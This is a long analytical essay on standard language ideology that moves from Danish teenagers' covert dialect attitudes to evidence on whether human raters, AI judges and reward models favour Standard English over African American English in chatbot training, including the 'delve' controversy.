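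Covert prestige is hard to test. If the only evidence that people secretly value a variety is that they keep using it, the explanation is circular. Coupland and Kristiansen therefore insist that researchers measure hidden attitudes separately from use. They also question Labov's later conclusion that hidden and open rankings are much the same, because his informants probably knew they were giving opinions about language.

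### What Danish teenagers preferred without knowing it

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen designed a study to separate the two kinds of judgement. In 2005 and 2006 they tested more than 600 pupils aged 15 or 16 in Copenhagen and four other places. Grondelaers and Kristiansen describe the procedure.

The pupils heard twelve speakers of about their own age, each talking for some 30 seconds about what makes a good teacher. Two male and two female speakers represented each of three accents: a conservative Copenhagen accent close to the traditional standard, a modern Copenhagen accent rooted in the city's working-class speech, and the local accent.

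The pupils heard the recordings a second time and rated each speaker on eight seven-point scales, such as *intelligent* to *stupid* and *cool* to *uncool*. The researchers collected the forms and asked what the experiment was about, and nobody suggested attitudes to dialects. The researchers then revealed that the voices represented different ways of speaking Danish and played them a third time. This time the pupils rated how standard each voice sounded and guessed whether the speaker came from Copenhagen or a town nearby. Finally, they ranked a list of names of Danish varieties by preference.

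| What the pupils judged | Knew it was about language? | Order, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent, conscientious | No | Conservative, modern, local |
| Goal-directed, trustworthy | No | Conservative and modern level, then local |
| Self-assured, fascinating, cool, nice | No | Modern, conservative, local |
| How standard the voice sounded | Yes | Conservative, then modern and local level |
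| Names of varieties | Yes | Local, conservative, modern |

The pupils ranked the name of their local variety first, but they rated speakers who sounded local lowest. In Vinderup, the westernmost site, they placed the name for Copenhagen speech second from last out of eleven, yet rated speakers with Copenhagen accents above those with local ones. In Copenhagen and nearby Næstved, the name for Copenhagen speech ranked above the name for the standard. According to *The macro-level social meanings of late-modern Danish accents* (2009), the researchers designed the study to falsify an earlier finding of two conflicting value systems, but the results strongly confirmed that finding.

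The two tasks differ in more than the pupils' awareness of what is being tested, since a dialect's name can bring to mind an old rural form that no teenager speaks. But earlier Danish experiments that used recorded voices without hiding their purpose produced results similar to the ranking of names. Awareness therefore seems to matter more than the type of task. Soukup's pilot in Oman suggests that people can reveal a bias knowingly, but the Danish pupils show that the opinions people state openly can also be the opposite of those they reveal unknowingly.

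Kristiansen, Pharao and Maegaard report in *Controlled manipulation of intonational difference* that when pupils outside the capital guessed where speakers came from, they usually placed the modern and local voices correctly. They split evenly over the conservative voices, although all of those speakers were from Copenhagen. This may mean that the conservative accent, like RP, had lost its association with a place. The researchers caution that pupils may instead have tried to assign equal numbers of voices to each town.

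The hidden ranking also fits what has happened to Danish. Local dialects have largely disappeared, and modern Copenhagen speech has spread across the country. Pharao, in *Understanding standard language*, reports that the hidden ranking predicts language change in several regions but the open ranking does not. However, the traditional dialects were dead or dying by about 1980, long before these pupils were born, so the pupils may have thought less of local speech because it was already in decline.

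The Danish results also do not settle why earlier generations kept speaking dialects that they openly disparaged. Grondelaers and Kristiansen suppose that those speakers secretly valued their dialects as signs of solidarity. They infer this attitude from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because no comparable experiments exist from that time.

Pharao found that a regional form can make a word harder to recognise. He played real and invented words to 32 listeners from Copenhagen and 32 from the Aarhus area, who pressed a key to show whether each was a Danish word. They wrongly rejected 14 per cent of real words with an Aarhus ending, compared with 6 per cent of those with the Copenhagen ending. The two groups did not detectably differ, so the Aarhus listeners were rejecting a form used in their own region. A listener who fails to recognise a regional form may easily take it for a mistake,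 although the study does not show that these listeners disapproved of it.

### When a standard loosens

Linguists now hear regional and social accents even from newsreaders at Europe's official broadcasters. Coupland and Kristiansen distinguish two changes that could explain this. In destandardisation, people stop believing in a single best variety, and different groups come to value different ways of speaking. In demotisation, people still believe in a best variety but come to see a formerly low-status one as the best.

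Denmark is a case of demotisation. Modern Copenhagen speech has spread from the street to the television news, but boys and girls of every social background across the country rank the accents the same way. Coupland and Kristiansen conclude that the idea of a best language is stronger in Denmark than ever. Norway is nearer the other extreme, and they consider it an open question whether it has a standard spoken language. As Denmark shows, greater variety on the air is weak evidence that a standard has lost influence. Better evidence would be listeners in different places or social groups beginning to rank the same voices differently.

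Someone studying another setting, including one where paid raters choose between chatbot replies, can look for five marks of a variety that has become "correct":

1. One variety has become the model although others were available, and its speakers have less to learn than everyone else.
2. Someone has written its rules down, and people consult them to settle disputes. An unspoken agreement can do the same work but is harder to detect.
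3. Gatekeepers apply the norm and control something that others want, such as a school grade, publication or a job.
4. People who lose by the norm accept it, for example by calling their own forms mistakes. Because open and hidden judgements can differ, a test should include questions that do not mention language.
5. People have forgotten the norm's origin. They defend it as logical, clear or neutral, and do not mention whose usage it was.

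## Finding out whose idea of good language the raters apply

A chatbot's unequal treatment of accents doesn't show that raters caused it, though popular accounts of chatbot English often assume that raters pass on their own ideas about correctness. In Anthropology News in 2024, the linguistic anthropologist Sarah Dreher argued that standard language ideology reached ChatGPT through the people who supplied its data and judgements, including about 40 contractors. Her evidence is a pair of replies about the meaning of life. When she asked for a "general american accent", ChatGPT used ordinary spelling. When she asked for a Southern one, it wrote *lovin'* and *findin'*, although most Americans pronounce such words that way in casual speech. This is a double standard, but the model could have learned it from novels without raters, since Mark Twain spelled Southern speech this way in the nineteenth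 century.

Better evidence comes from how companies recruit and instruct raters, and from experiments on what raters choose. Raters may apply their own taste or guess what an employer wants. Suppose a rater in Manila rejects a reply containing "who keep dragging you". If she thinks the phrase is bad English, hiring different raters might change the result. If she has nothing against it but expects the client to object, her replacement would probably make the same guess, and the developer would have to change the instructions instead.

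### Who gets hired

Ouyang and colleagues describe in detail how they hired raters for InstructGPT, but do not mention a grammar test. Candidates marked texts as sensitive or not, ranked several replies to the same request, and wrote answers to delicate requests. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own labels and rankings, and gave the written answers a score, looking for about six out of seven.

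A ranking test can select raters by their taste in language without mentioning language. A candidate who preferred plain replies where the researchers preferred polished ones would have lost marks. But the raters' shared taste does not seem to have come from the test. Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, and its members agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent in the tested group. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from.

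Meta tested prospective annotators' language directly, with a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style that Touvron and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper on the Llama 2 models. Someone who writes well only in a non-standard variety would probably fail. Those who pass have shown that they know standard English, but they don't necessarily dislike other varieties.

Annotation companies may screen applicants for English before a developer sees any candidates. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, as well as managers and engineers in several countries. All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, which their employers required even though the work called for no previous experience. A manager in Kenya said that requiring a degree was a quick way to exclude people who lacked computer skills or could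 not read and write English well enough. Most of the 25 annotators labelled images for the makers of self-driving cars, so the interviews are evidence about recruitment but not about how annotators judge prose.

Few developers have said much about who their raters are. Nineteen of the roughly 40 InstructGPT raters answered a voluntary questionnaire. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, reports that 53 per cent of these respondents (about ten people) were from Southeast Asia and 17 per cent (about three) were from the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or later work. Two years before InstructGPT, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used human comparisons to train a model to write summaries, and its raters were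 more likely to be White and American than InstructGPT's. Explaining today's chatbots by their raters' nationality therefore means extrapolating from a few dozen people on projects that recruited differently.

Only nine of the 50 papers on large models that Kirk and colleagues reviewed documented their raters well. The typical rater in those nine was an English-speaking crowdworker in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree. In one project, 20 people supplied 80 per cent of the feedback. In another, five people supplied half of it, an average of a tenth each, so one person's dislike of *ain't* could have noticeably affected the data.

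Even complete records of nationality would not show whose norm the raters apply. The French Canadian students in Montreal rated men lower for speaking French, and a rater from Lagos or Atlanta may likewise judge local English by somebody else's standard. Researchers would learn more by asking raters which varieties they use at home, which one their school taught, and which one they think the client wants.

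### What raters are asked to reward

Ouyang and colleagues published the instructions for their final evaluations, which contain no rule about grammar or dialect. They told raters that a helpful reply uses clear language, and that "football" does not have to mean American football. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the reply they would prefer to get from a customer assistant.

That comparison implicitly invokes a workplace norm, because companies usually expect staff to write to customers in standard English. A rater who imagines a customer assistant will probably imagine standard grammar too. Raters also had to judge whether each reply was inappropriate for such an assistant, and they found InstructGPT's replies more suitable than GPT-3's. Grammar may have had little effect on these judgments, because raters could also have marked a reply inappropriate for being rude or irrelevant.

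The same instructions could support the opposite choice. Ouyang and colleagues wanted replies to answer the question a user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and to account for differences between countries. A careful rater could conclude that a Singaporean who writes in Singlish should get a reply in Singlish. The instructions used to collect the training data also differed somewhat from the published ones. They changed as the project went on, and they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

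Sometimes a user explicitly asks for standard English. One example prompt in the paper's appendix shows "She no go to sleep" translated into Standard American English, then gives the model another sentence to translate. A rater who picks the most standard reply to that prompt is following the request. Anyone counting standard replies in preference data should exclude these cases.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited native English speakers online to check 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. Under "fluency", raters had to say whether a text was grammatically incorrect or contained spelling mistakes. The question did not specify whose grammar to apply, so whether "They mine" passes depends on the grammar the rater has in mind.

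A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Fluency errors had no measurable effect, probably because fewer than 1 per cent of the texts contained any, so we can learn little from this result about how raters would treat a reply in AAE.

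According to Kirk and colleagues, some developers write detailed guidelines to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible, while others let raters interpret terms such as "helpful" as they see fit. Raters given detailed guidelines largely apply the guideline writers' idea of good language, whereas those given loose ones have to rely on what they learned about good writing at school or at work. Two datasets can therefore favour the same kind of English for different reasons.

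### How style changes what raters notice

Raters can reward a style while believing that they are judging something else. Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding instructions, hidden from the raters, to the models' prompts. They asked for authoritative and persuasive answers, as if the model knew the subject well, or cautious ones, as if it did not. They also asked for long words and technical terms, or for language that would suit a child. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 replies for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of these themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

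The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive replies. They reported more factual errors in hesitant replies than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because hesitant replies were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers, who reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex replies, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

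Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). These correlations alone do not show that raters rewarded tone, because better replies may also sound more confident. The errors raters missed are stronger evidence, since a confident tone does not make a false statement true. But that evidence depends on error counts by Hosking and colleagues, who admit the counts are not strictly unbiased.

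They also found that one flaw in a text can lower raters' scores for its other qualities. In their first experiment, some of the texts were replies to a different request from the one on the screen. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, though neither should depend on the request. If non-standard grammar has a similar effect, it could lower accuracy scores, where an investigator looking for dialect prejudice might not think to check.

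Hosking and colleagues compare their findings with research on language ideology, in which listeners judge a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness by accent. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because people can be assertive or hesitant in any dialect, and the experiment did not include replies that differed only in dialect.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that raters were less likely to label a tweet offensive if told it was probably in AAE. This is encouraging for developers because it means that changing the instructions can change the labels, even with the same raters. However, the raters were judging whether tweets were offensive, and someone who accepts AAE from another person may still not want it from a chatbot.

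Both experiments are early work, and the models Hosking and colleagues used are now several generations old. Later work also reports the human tendency they describe. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) cites a finding by Wu and Aji that people evaluating model output tend to give style more weight than content.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving raters matched replies to AAE users and varying the instructions. One group would get the developer's usual guidelines, and a second would also be told that the user is happy to receive AAE. If the preference for standard replies disappeared in the second group, raters had probably been guessing at what the user or client wanted. If it persisted, they were more likely applying a norm of their own. Some raters should score accuracy or helpfulness without knowing the study is about language,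 as in the Danish experiment.

### Quality checks and AI judges

Someone usually checks the raters' work, and this can also teach them what to prefer. In the Indian companies that Wang and colleagues studied, each checker inspected all the work of four or five annotators. A senior checker then inspected a sample, and a project manager looked at the work before delivery. One US client also hid test items among the ordinary tasks.

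Annotators had little influence over the criteria. One annotator labelled the grass beside roads, and the client rejected the work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. He pointed out that the distinction was useless behind a fence, where the car would never go. His superiors or the client (it is unclear from the interview which) attributed his objection to laziness.

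Checks like these could make a norm look more popular than it is, so high agreement among raters is poor evidence that they personally believe in it. Suppose a company measures how often each rater agrees with the others. A rater who doesn't mind "who keep dragging you", but expects colleagues to reject it, gets a better score by rejecting it too. If everyone reasons this way, the ratings will show strong agreement on standard grammar even though nobody cares about it.

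This is still only a possibility. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) cites interviews by Wang and colleagues as evidence that Western linguistic norms constrain annotators and tend to remove the annotators' own English from the data. But most of the annotators interviewed were labelling images, and their complaints were about targets, job security and unclear guidelines. Interviews with people who compare chatbot replies for a living would be much better evidence.

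When an AI judge replaces the raters, someone still has to specify what it should prefer. Kirk and colleagues describe a method by Bai and colleagues in which people write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a model gives feedback based on them. Kirk and colleagues object that a principle such as being "ethical and harmless" means different things to different people. "Clear" and "professional" have the same problem. A judge instructed to prefer the more professional reply will interpret the word based on its training data, much of which was written by people who thought that professionals write standard English.

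A practical advantage of AI judges is that a developer can test their instructions cheaply. The developer could have the judge compare a thousand matched pairs twice, the second time with an added sentence saying that grammar from other varieties of English is not an error. If many choices change, the original wording was at least partly responsible for the judge's preference for standard English. If few change, the preference probably comes from the judge's training, and better instructions will not reduce it much.

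### "Delve" as a test case

The best-known claim that raters' own English ended up in a chatbot concerns the verb *delve*. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that *delves* rose from 0.2 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.4 in 2024 in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote abstracts for the study, it used *delves* 183 times per million words.

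In an April 2024 *Guardian* article, which Ugwuanyi quotes at length, the journalist Alex Hern wrote that *delve* is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that workers in Africa had passed it on to the models they helped train. If he is right, the formal English of a former colony shaped the writing of American software through badly paid workers, reversing the usual direction of influence.

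This can be true only if raters prefer text that contains such words, and prefer it because of their variety of English. Juzek and Ward have tested the first condition twice.

In a 2024 experiment, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for each of 30 papers. One contained at least three of 21 overused words, such as *intricate*, *underscores* and *delves*, and the other contained none. Each of 201 participants in India chose between the two versions for five of the papers, with other pairs mixed in as decoys. After exclusions, 607 relevant choices remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the overused words, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.17).

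In half of the pairs, one abstract had a form of *delve* in its first sentence, and participants significantly preferred the other. In the remaining pairs, they slightly preferred the abstracts with the overused words, but the difference was again within the range of chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated *delve* with AI. They also think their method partly caused the result, because a model that has to use a word like *surpasses* where it doesn't fit will write a worse abstract.

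The second experiment, from August 2025, avoided forcing words into the text. Juzek and Ward compared a base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with the finished chat version, and scored each word by how much more often the chat version used it. *Firstly*, *reliance* and *nuanced* scored very high. They then had the chat version write 500 abstracts for each of 50 papers, and discarded any that contained *delve* or other notorious words. From the rest they chose 30 pairs. Both abstracts in a pair reported the same research at about the same length, but one had many more high-scoring words.

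The 400 participants were recruited in Global South countries where English is official or widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They chose the abstract with more of the model's favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

This figure leaves out 46.8 per cent of the participants. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 people for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too few items. The exclusions may have made the preference look smaller than it would be in a real workforce. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, and those raters were the most likely to be excluded.

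The result is also less certain than it first appears. The main statistical test (p < 0.01) treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each remaining participant made about 19 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the very high significance it reports is for a difference from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50 per cent. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. On that basis, 52.4 per cent is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and the plausible range runs from about 49 to 55 per cent. The experiment therefore suggests a small preference without ruling out that there is none. (How much a preference of this size would matter depends on how far training enlarges it.)

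Even if the preference were well established, the experiment would not show that it came from African English. It had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, where people might have chosen the same abstracts. Age is another possible explanation, because the participants were 30 on average and almost all the words that models overuse were already becoming more common before chatbots. Juzek and Ward had also removed *delve* from the abstracts, so the experiment cannot explain why models overuse that word.

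The claim about Nigerian usage has also found little support. In 2024 Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and found no variety of English in which they are especially common. This is a weak test, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. *Delve* occurs once or twice per million words in Wikipedia and news text, so a real difference between countries could easily fail to show up in collections that small.

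Ugwuanyi used a much larger corpus of online news. *Delve into* stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 occurrences per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.7 in 2023 and was 4.4 in 2024. The countries and territories with the highest rates included Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, but not Nigeria or Ghana.

These figures are evidence against treating *delve* as a distinctively Nigerian word, but they do not quite refute Hern. He compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigerians could use the word more than the British without using it more than everyone else. He was also writing about business English, which may differ from the English used in news. Any articles from after 2022 also complicate the comparison, because journalists in some countries may have used chatbots more than those in others. A corpus of business writing from before ChatGPT would be a fairer test.

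The public quarrel over *delve* was more about who may judge English than about how often people use the word. It began on 7 April 2024, when the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that he had noticed the word in an email proposing a project. He said he disliked *delve*, but his point was that it showed ChatGPT had written the text. The post drew more than 17 million views. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. One recalled that teachers had flogged pupils for speaking their own languages in school, and said that people in the West now doubted their English anyway.

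Hern wrote his article during this dispute, and called it "the final indignity" that African English now sounds like AI. Ugwuanyi takes the phrase to mean that it is undesirable for AI to sound African. It reads more naturally as sympathy for African writers, whom readers will now mistake for machines. Ugwuanyi has better evidence in a LinkedIn post by Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, who described Nigerian usage as "linguistic quirks" and asked readers whether they had toned down ChatGPT's "flowery outputs".

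*Delve* is standard English. Dictionaries include it, schools teach it, and no grammar book forbids it. The quarrel was over two styles of standard English, the formal one that many people learn in the classroom and the plainer one that readers like Graham prefer. Raters may have put the word into ChatGPT, but that did not make Graham admire it, and a Nigerian applicant who uses it in a letter may now have to prove that a person wrote the letter.

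When Juzek and Ward repeated their measurement with a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, *delves* had fallen from 183 to 23 occurrences per million words. They could not tell whether OpenAI had intervened, raters had turned against the word, or the method had distorted the comparison. Over the same period, *underscores* rose from 60 to 1,049, so anyone tracking only *delve* would have wrongly concluded that the overuse of such words was nearly over.

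## Measuring a reward model's preference between varieties

Raters are hard to test in large numbers, and Juzek and Ward had to exclude almost half of theirs. A reward model is much easier to study because it can score thousands of replies quickly. If it scores "your sister, who keeps dragging you to the movies" above "your sister, who keep dragging you to the movies", training with it will tend to make *keeps* more likely in a chatbot's replies.

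The test adapts the matched guise technique, replacing one speaker's two voices with two versions of a text. An investigator writes a reply in two varieties, has the reward model score each version as an answer to the same request, and subtracts one score from the other. The average difference over many replies shows which variety the model tends to score higher.

Reward scores have no fixed unit. In the tests for *The Dialect Tax*, the scores for single words had a standard deviation of 0.06 in one reward model and 3.97 in another, so a half-point gap would be huge in the first and slight in the second. Researchers therefore divide the average gap by a measure of how much the results vary, which gives an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

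A model trained with DPO has no separate scorer, but its own probabilities provide an equivalent:

score = log (probability of the reply after DPO ÷ probability of the reply before DPO)

Suppose DPO made the SAE version of a reply three times as likely as before and the AAE version twice as likely. Their scores are log 3 (about 1.10) and log 2 (about 0.69). Training raised the probability of both versions but favoured the SAE one by 0.41.

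A gap in reward scores between two versions of a text may have causes other than variety. The versions may differ in length or in how unusual their wording is, or one may be a poor conversion of the other. These problems affect how much we can conclude from the largest study of the question.

### Seventeen reward models and a converted benchmark

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 openly available reward models, five of which were DPO models. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each request with a better and a worse reply. People had chosen the better reply for some items, and for others it was the one from a stronger model. Removing items that contained computer code left 1,843, almost all in SAE.

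They converted these items into AAE with two programs. One applies ten rules that mostly change grammar, for example by dropping *is*. The other applies ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation, so that *with* may become *wiff*.

The first experiment tested whether the models could still pick the better reply when the request and both replies were in AAE. On the original SAE items, their accuracy ranged from 70 to 89 per cent. All 17 did worse in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly scored a refusal above the reply "1234" when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored "1234" higher when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the refusal was also in AAE.

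This experiment measures how well the models work on AAE. Both candidate replies were in the same variety, so it cannot show which variety the models prefer. To measure that preference, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of the SAE and AAE versions of each text. Every model favoured SAE, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03.

A third experiment tested whether the models reward a reply for matching the user's variety. Speakers often adjust their speech towards that of the person they are talking to, which sociolinguists call convergence. A reward model that rewarded convergence would prefer the AAE reply when the request was in AAE and the SAE reply when it was in SAE. All 17 models preferred the SAE reply in both cases, by 0.39 to 0.96 for SAE requests and by 0.34 to 0.85 for AAE requests. The user's variety made almost no difference to the average effect, which was 0.62 for SAE requests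 and 0.57 for AAE requests.

If these results hold for real AAE, they are close to what the third link in the argument requires. The reward signal would favour standard English even in a private reply to someone who had written in AAE, where there is the least need to be widely understood.

### Pairs that people wrote

Mire and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 2,365 human-written pairs. The AAE texts were mostly tweets, with some other online writing and transcribed speech, and people had rewritten each one in SAE. This time the effects ran from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAE. Eleven of the 17 models leaned towards AAE, nine of them significantly, and the other six leaned significantly towards SAE.

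The table gives effect sizes for five of the models and the average for all 17. Positive numbers favour SAE.

| Reward model | Converted benchmark | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.68 | −0.07 |

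The models that most favour SAE on one dataset are mostly not the ones that most favour it on the other. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, for example, has the weakest preference for SAE on the converted benchmark and the strongest on the human-written pairs. We would expect more agreement if both datasets measured the same underlying preference between SAE and AAE.

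Mire and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the unusual form of the human-written data. Reward models learn to score replies to requests, but the tweets came with no request, so they left that part blank. It is unclear what a reward model's score means when the text isn't a reply to anything. Mire and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore rely mainly on the benchmark.

The datasets also differ in which version came first. The benchmark starts with SAE text that a program converted into AAE, while the human-written pairs start with AAE text that a person converted into SAE. Both sets of results could therefore partly reflect a preference for originals over conversions. To test this, researchers could ask AAE speakers to write replies for others to convert into SAE, and SAE speakers to write replies for AAE speakers to convert into AAE. If the originals scored higher in both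 sets, conversion would be lowering scores, but if SAE scored higher in both, variety would be the better explanation.

The human-written pairs also mix grammar with spelling and punctuation. One AAE tweet from the larger of the two collections begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "its about to go down nite nite". The SAE version adds *is*, but it also writes *upstairs* as one word, inserts an apostrophe and full stops, and changes *nite nite* to *Night night*. Only the missing *is* belongs to AAE grammar. The rest is casual typing, which speakers of any variety might produce, so a preference for either version could reflect its level of formality.

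### Clumsy conversion

Programs that convert text to AAE can make mistakes that no AAE speaker would make. In one reply, a program changed "healthy ways to manage any negative feelings" to "healthy wase to manned any negative feelings". In another item, the question was 45 divided by 9, and the correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." The reward model scored the wrong answer, "22.5", higher. An AAE speaker would probably also find the correct answer hard to read, so its low score is weak evidence of prejudice.

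Both programs' developers had AAE speakers check the output. For the grammar program, speakers accepted at least 91.4 per cent of the changes each rule made. Even at that rate, mistakes accumulate in a long reply. If each change had a 91.4 per cent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, a reply with ten changes would have only a 41 per cent chance of being free of mistakes. For the respelling program, linguistics students who spoke AAE rated the converted texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Phonetic spelling is common in social media posts, which is what they were rating, but it probably looks stranger in a formal paragraph about identity theft.

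Mire and colleagues also ran their texts through a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles tweets associated with different racial groups. The better replies in the benchmark had an average AAE score of 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after it, whereas the human-written AAE texts scored 0.39. By this measure, the reward models reacted strongly to text that barely resembles AAE and much less consistently to text that resembles it more closely. But the classifier learned from tweets, so it may fail to recognise AAE in more formal writing.

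Conversion may also explain some of the lost accuracy. The rules can change more in a long reply than in a short one, and they leave some short replies unchanged. In four of the eight errors that Mire and colleagues print, the reply wrongly scored higher was very short and had at most one altered word. Two of these replies were just numbers, "1234" and "22.5". The reward models may have scored such replies higher because conversion had damaged them less. Eight examples are too few to show how common this was, but researchers could check by comparing only replies of similar length.

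The benchmark shows that these models score a chatbot reply lower after a program converts it into something like AAE. The human-written pairs are evidence against a general penalty for AAE. Neither dataset shows how a reward model would score a helpful reply that an AAE speaker wrote to a real request. Mire and colleagues suggest collecting such replies, which would be the most useful next step.

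### Length and rarity

Even a perfect conversion can change a text's length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long replies high scores regardless of how helpful they are. An AAE version that leaves out *is* and *has* will usually be a little shorter, so it could score slightly lower for that reason. DPO scores are particularly prone to this because they add up a log-probability term for every token.

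The rarity of AAE in the training data is harder to deal with. The public datasets used to train 13 of the models in Mire and colleagues' study had average AAE scores between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as the unconverted benchmark replies. The raters behind those datasets would therefore have had few chances to choose between an SAE reply and an AAE one. If the reward models still prefer SAE, they may have learned to penalize ordinary mistakes and generalized this to AAE, or they may have inherited the preference from the language models they were built from. They may also give lower scores to anything unfamiliar.

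There is some evidence that reward models penalise unfamiliar text in general. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI judges favour text they find easy to predict. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores vary with the style of the model that wrote a reply, possibly because some styles are common in the training data. A reward model that gave lower scores to all unfamiliar text would still push AAE out of a chatbot's replies. But it would also push out rare forms that carry no stigma, so it would be a mistake to attribute the effect to standard language ideology. The remedy would differ too, and might simply be to add more AAE to the training data.

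A gap in scores between languages does not necessarily reflect a difference in prestige. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared the scores that AI judges and reward models gave the same content in several languages. Both scored Hindi and Hebrew among the highest, and the reward models gave English the lowest average score. These results would be poor evidence that Hindi has more prestige than English in the technology industry.

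One way to separate variety from length and rarity is to fit an equation to the results for many pairs:

score gap = *a* + *b* × (difference in length) + *c* × (difference in predictability)

The number *a* estimates the gap that would remain if the two versions were equally long and equally predictable. If *a* is close to zero, length and predictability account for the average preference. The method requires some pairs in which the AAE version is about as predictable as the SAE one. Such pairs are uncommon. *The Dialect Tax* reports that, on one large set of human-written tweet pairs, the AAE version was harder for language models to predict 92 per cent of the time.

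Researchers can also add a third version that is about as hard to predict as the AAE, but for a different reason. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly, was 2.89 times as high for the AAE tweets in that set as for the SAE ones. Randomly deleting 5 per cent of the characters from the SAE tweets raised their perplexity to 3.06 times its original level. If a reward model penalised the damaged SAE as heavily as the AAE, unfamiliarity could explain the whole gap between AAE and SAE. A heavier penalty for AAE would suggest a cause more specific than unfamiliarity. Missing letters are mistakes in every variety, though, so researchers should also try unusual forms that carry no stigma, such as the British *shan't* in a reply to an American.

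### Changing the question instead of the reply

The reward model experiment in Elle's *The Dialect Tax* appears at first to contradict Mire and colleagues. It tested ten reward models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, none of them among the earlier study's 17. It used 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both SAE and AAE, with the same correct answer for both versions.

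Eight of the ten models scored the two versions differently by a statistically significant margin. Five gave higher scores when the problem was in SAE, and three when it was in AAE. Across models, average scores were higher with SAE for programming problems and with AAE for logic and planning, with no significant difference for mathematics. None of the task effects exceeded 0.25. These averages pool models with very different scoring scales, so the models with the widest scales had the most influence.

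Two of the reward models came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and were built on two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the base version favoured SAE by 0.41 points, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAE by 0.19. A reward model's preference can therefore depend on the language model it is built on as well as on the raters.

In a further test, reward models scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Items that occurred only in the AAE texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher on average than items that occurred only in the SAE texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*, with an average effect of 0.27. This is evidence that reward models do not penalise every word associated with a dialect, but the two lists are not matched for meaning,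 as *Calculate* and *lil* show. AAE speakers also say *calculate*, which counts as an SAE item only because it happened not to appear in the AAE texts.

The two studies changed different parts of the conversation, which makes their results easier to reconcile. In their third experiment, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the variety of the reply, while *The Dialect Tax* kept the reply the same and changed the variety of the prompt. A reward model's scores could depend very little on the variety the user writes in and still strongly favor replies in standard English.

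A reward model directly trains a chatbot to write standard English only if it prefers standard English in the chatbot's replies. Suppose it instead takes half a point off every conversation in which the user writes AAE. A good reply falls from 3 points to 2.5, and a worse one falls from 2 to 1.5. The good reply still wins by one point, and a reply in SAE gains no advantage over one in AAE. The deduction could still affect training if a developer used the scores to decide which conversations to keep as training data, because the developer would then discard more conversations with AAE speakers.

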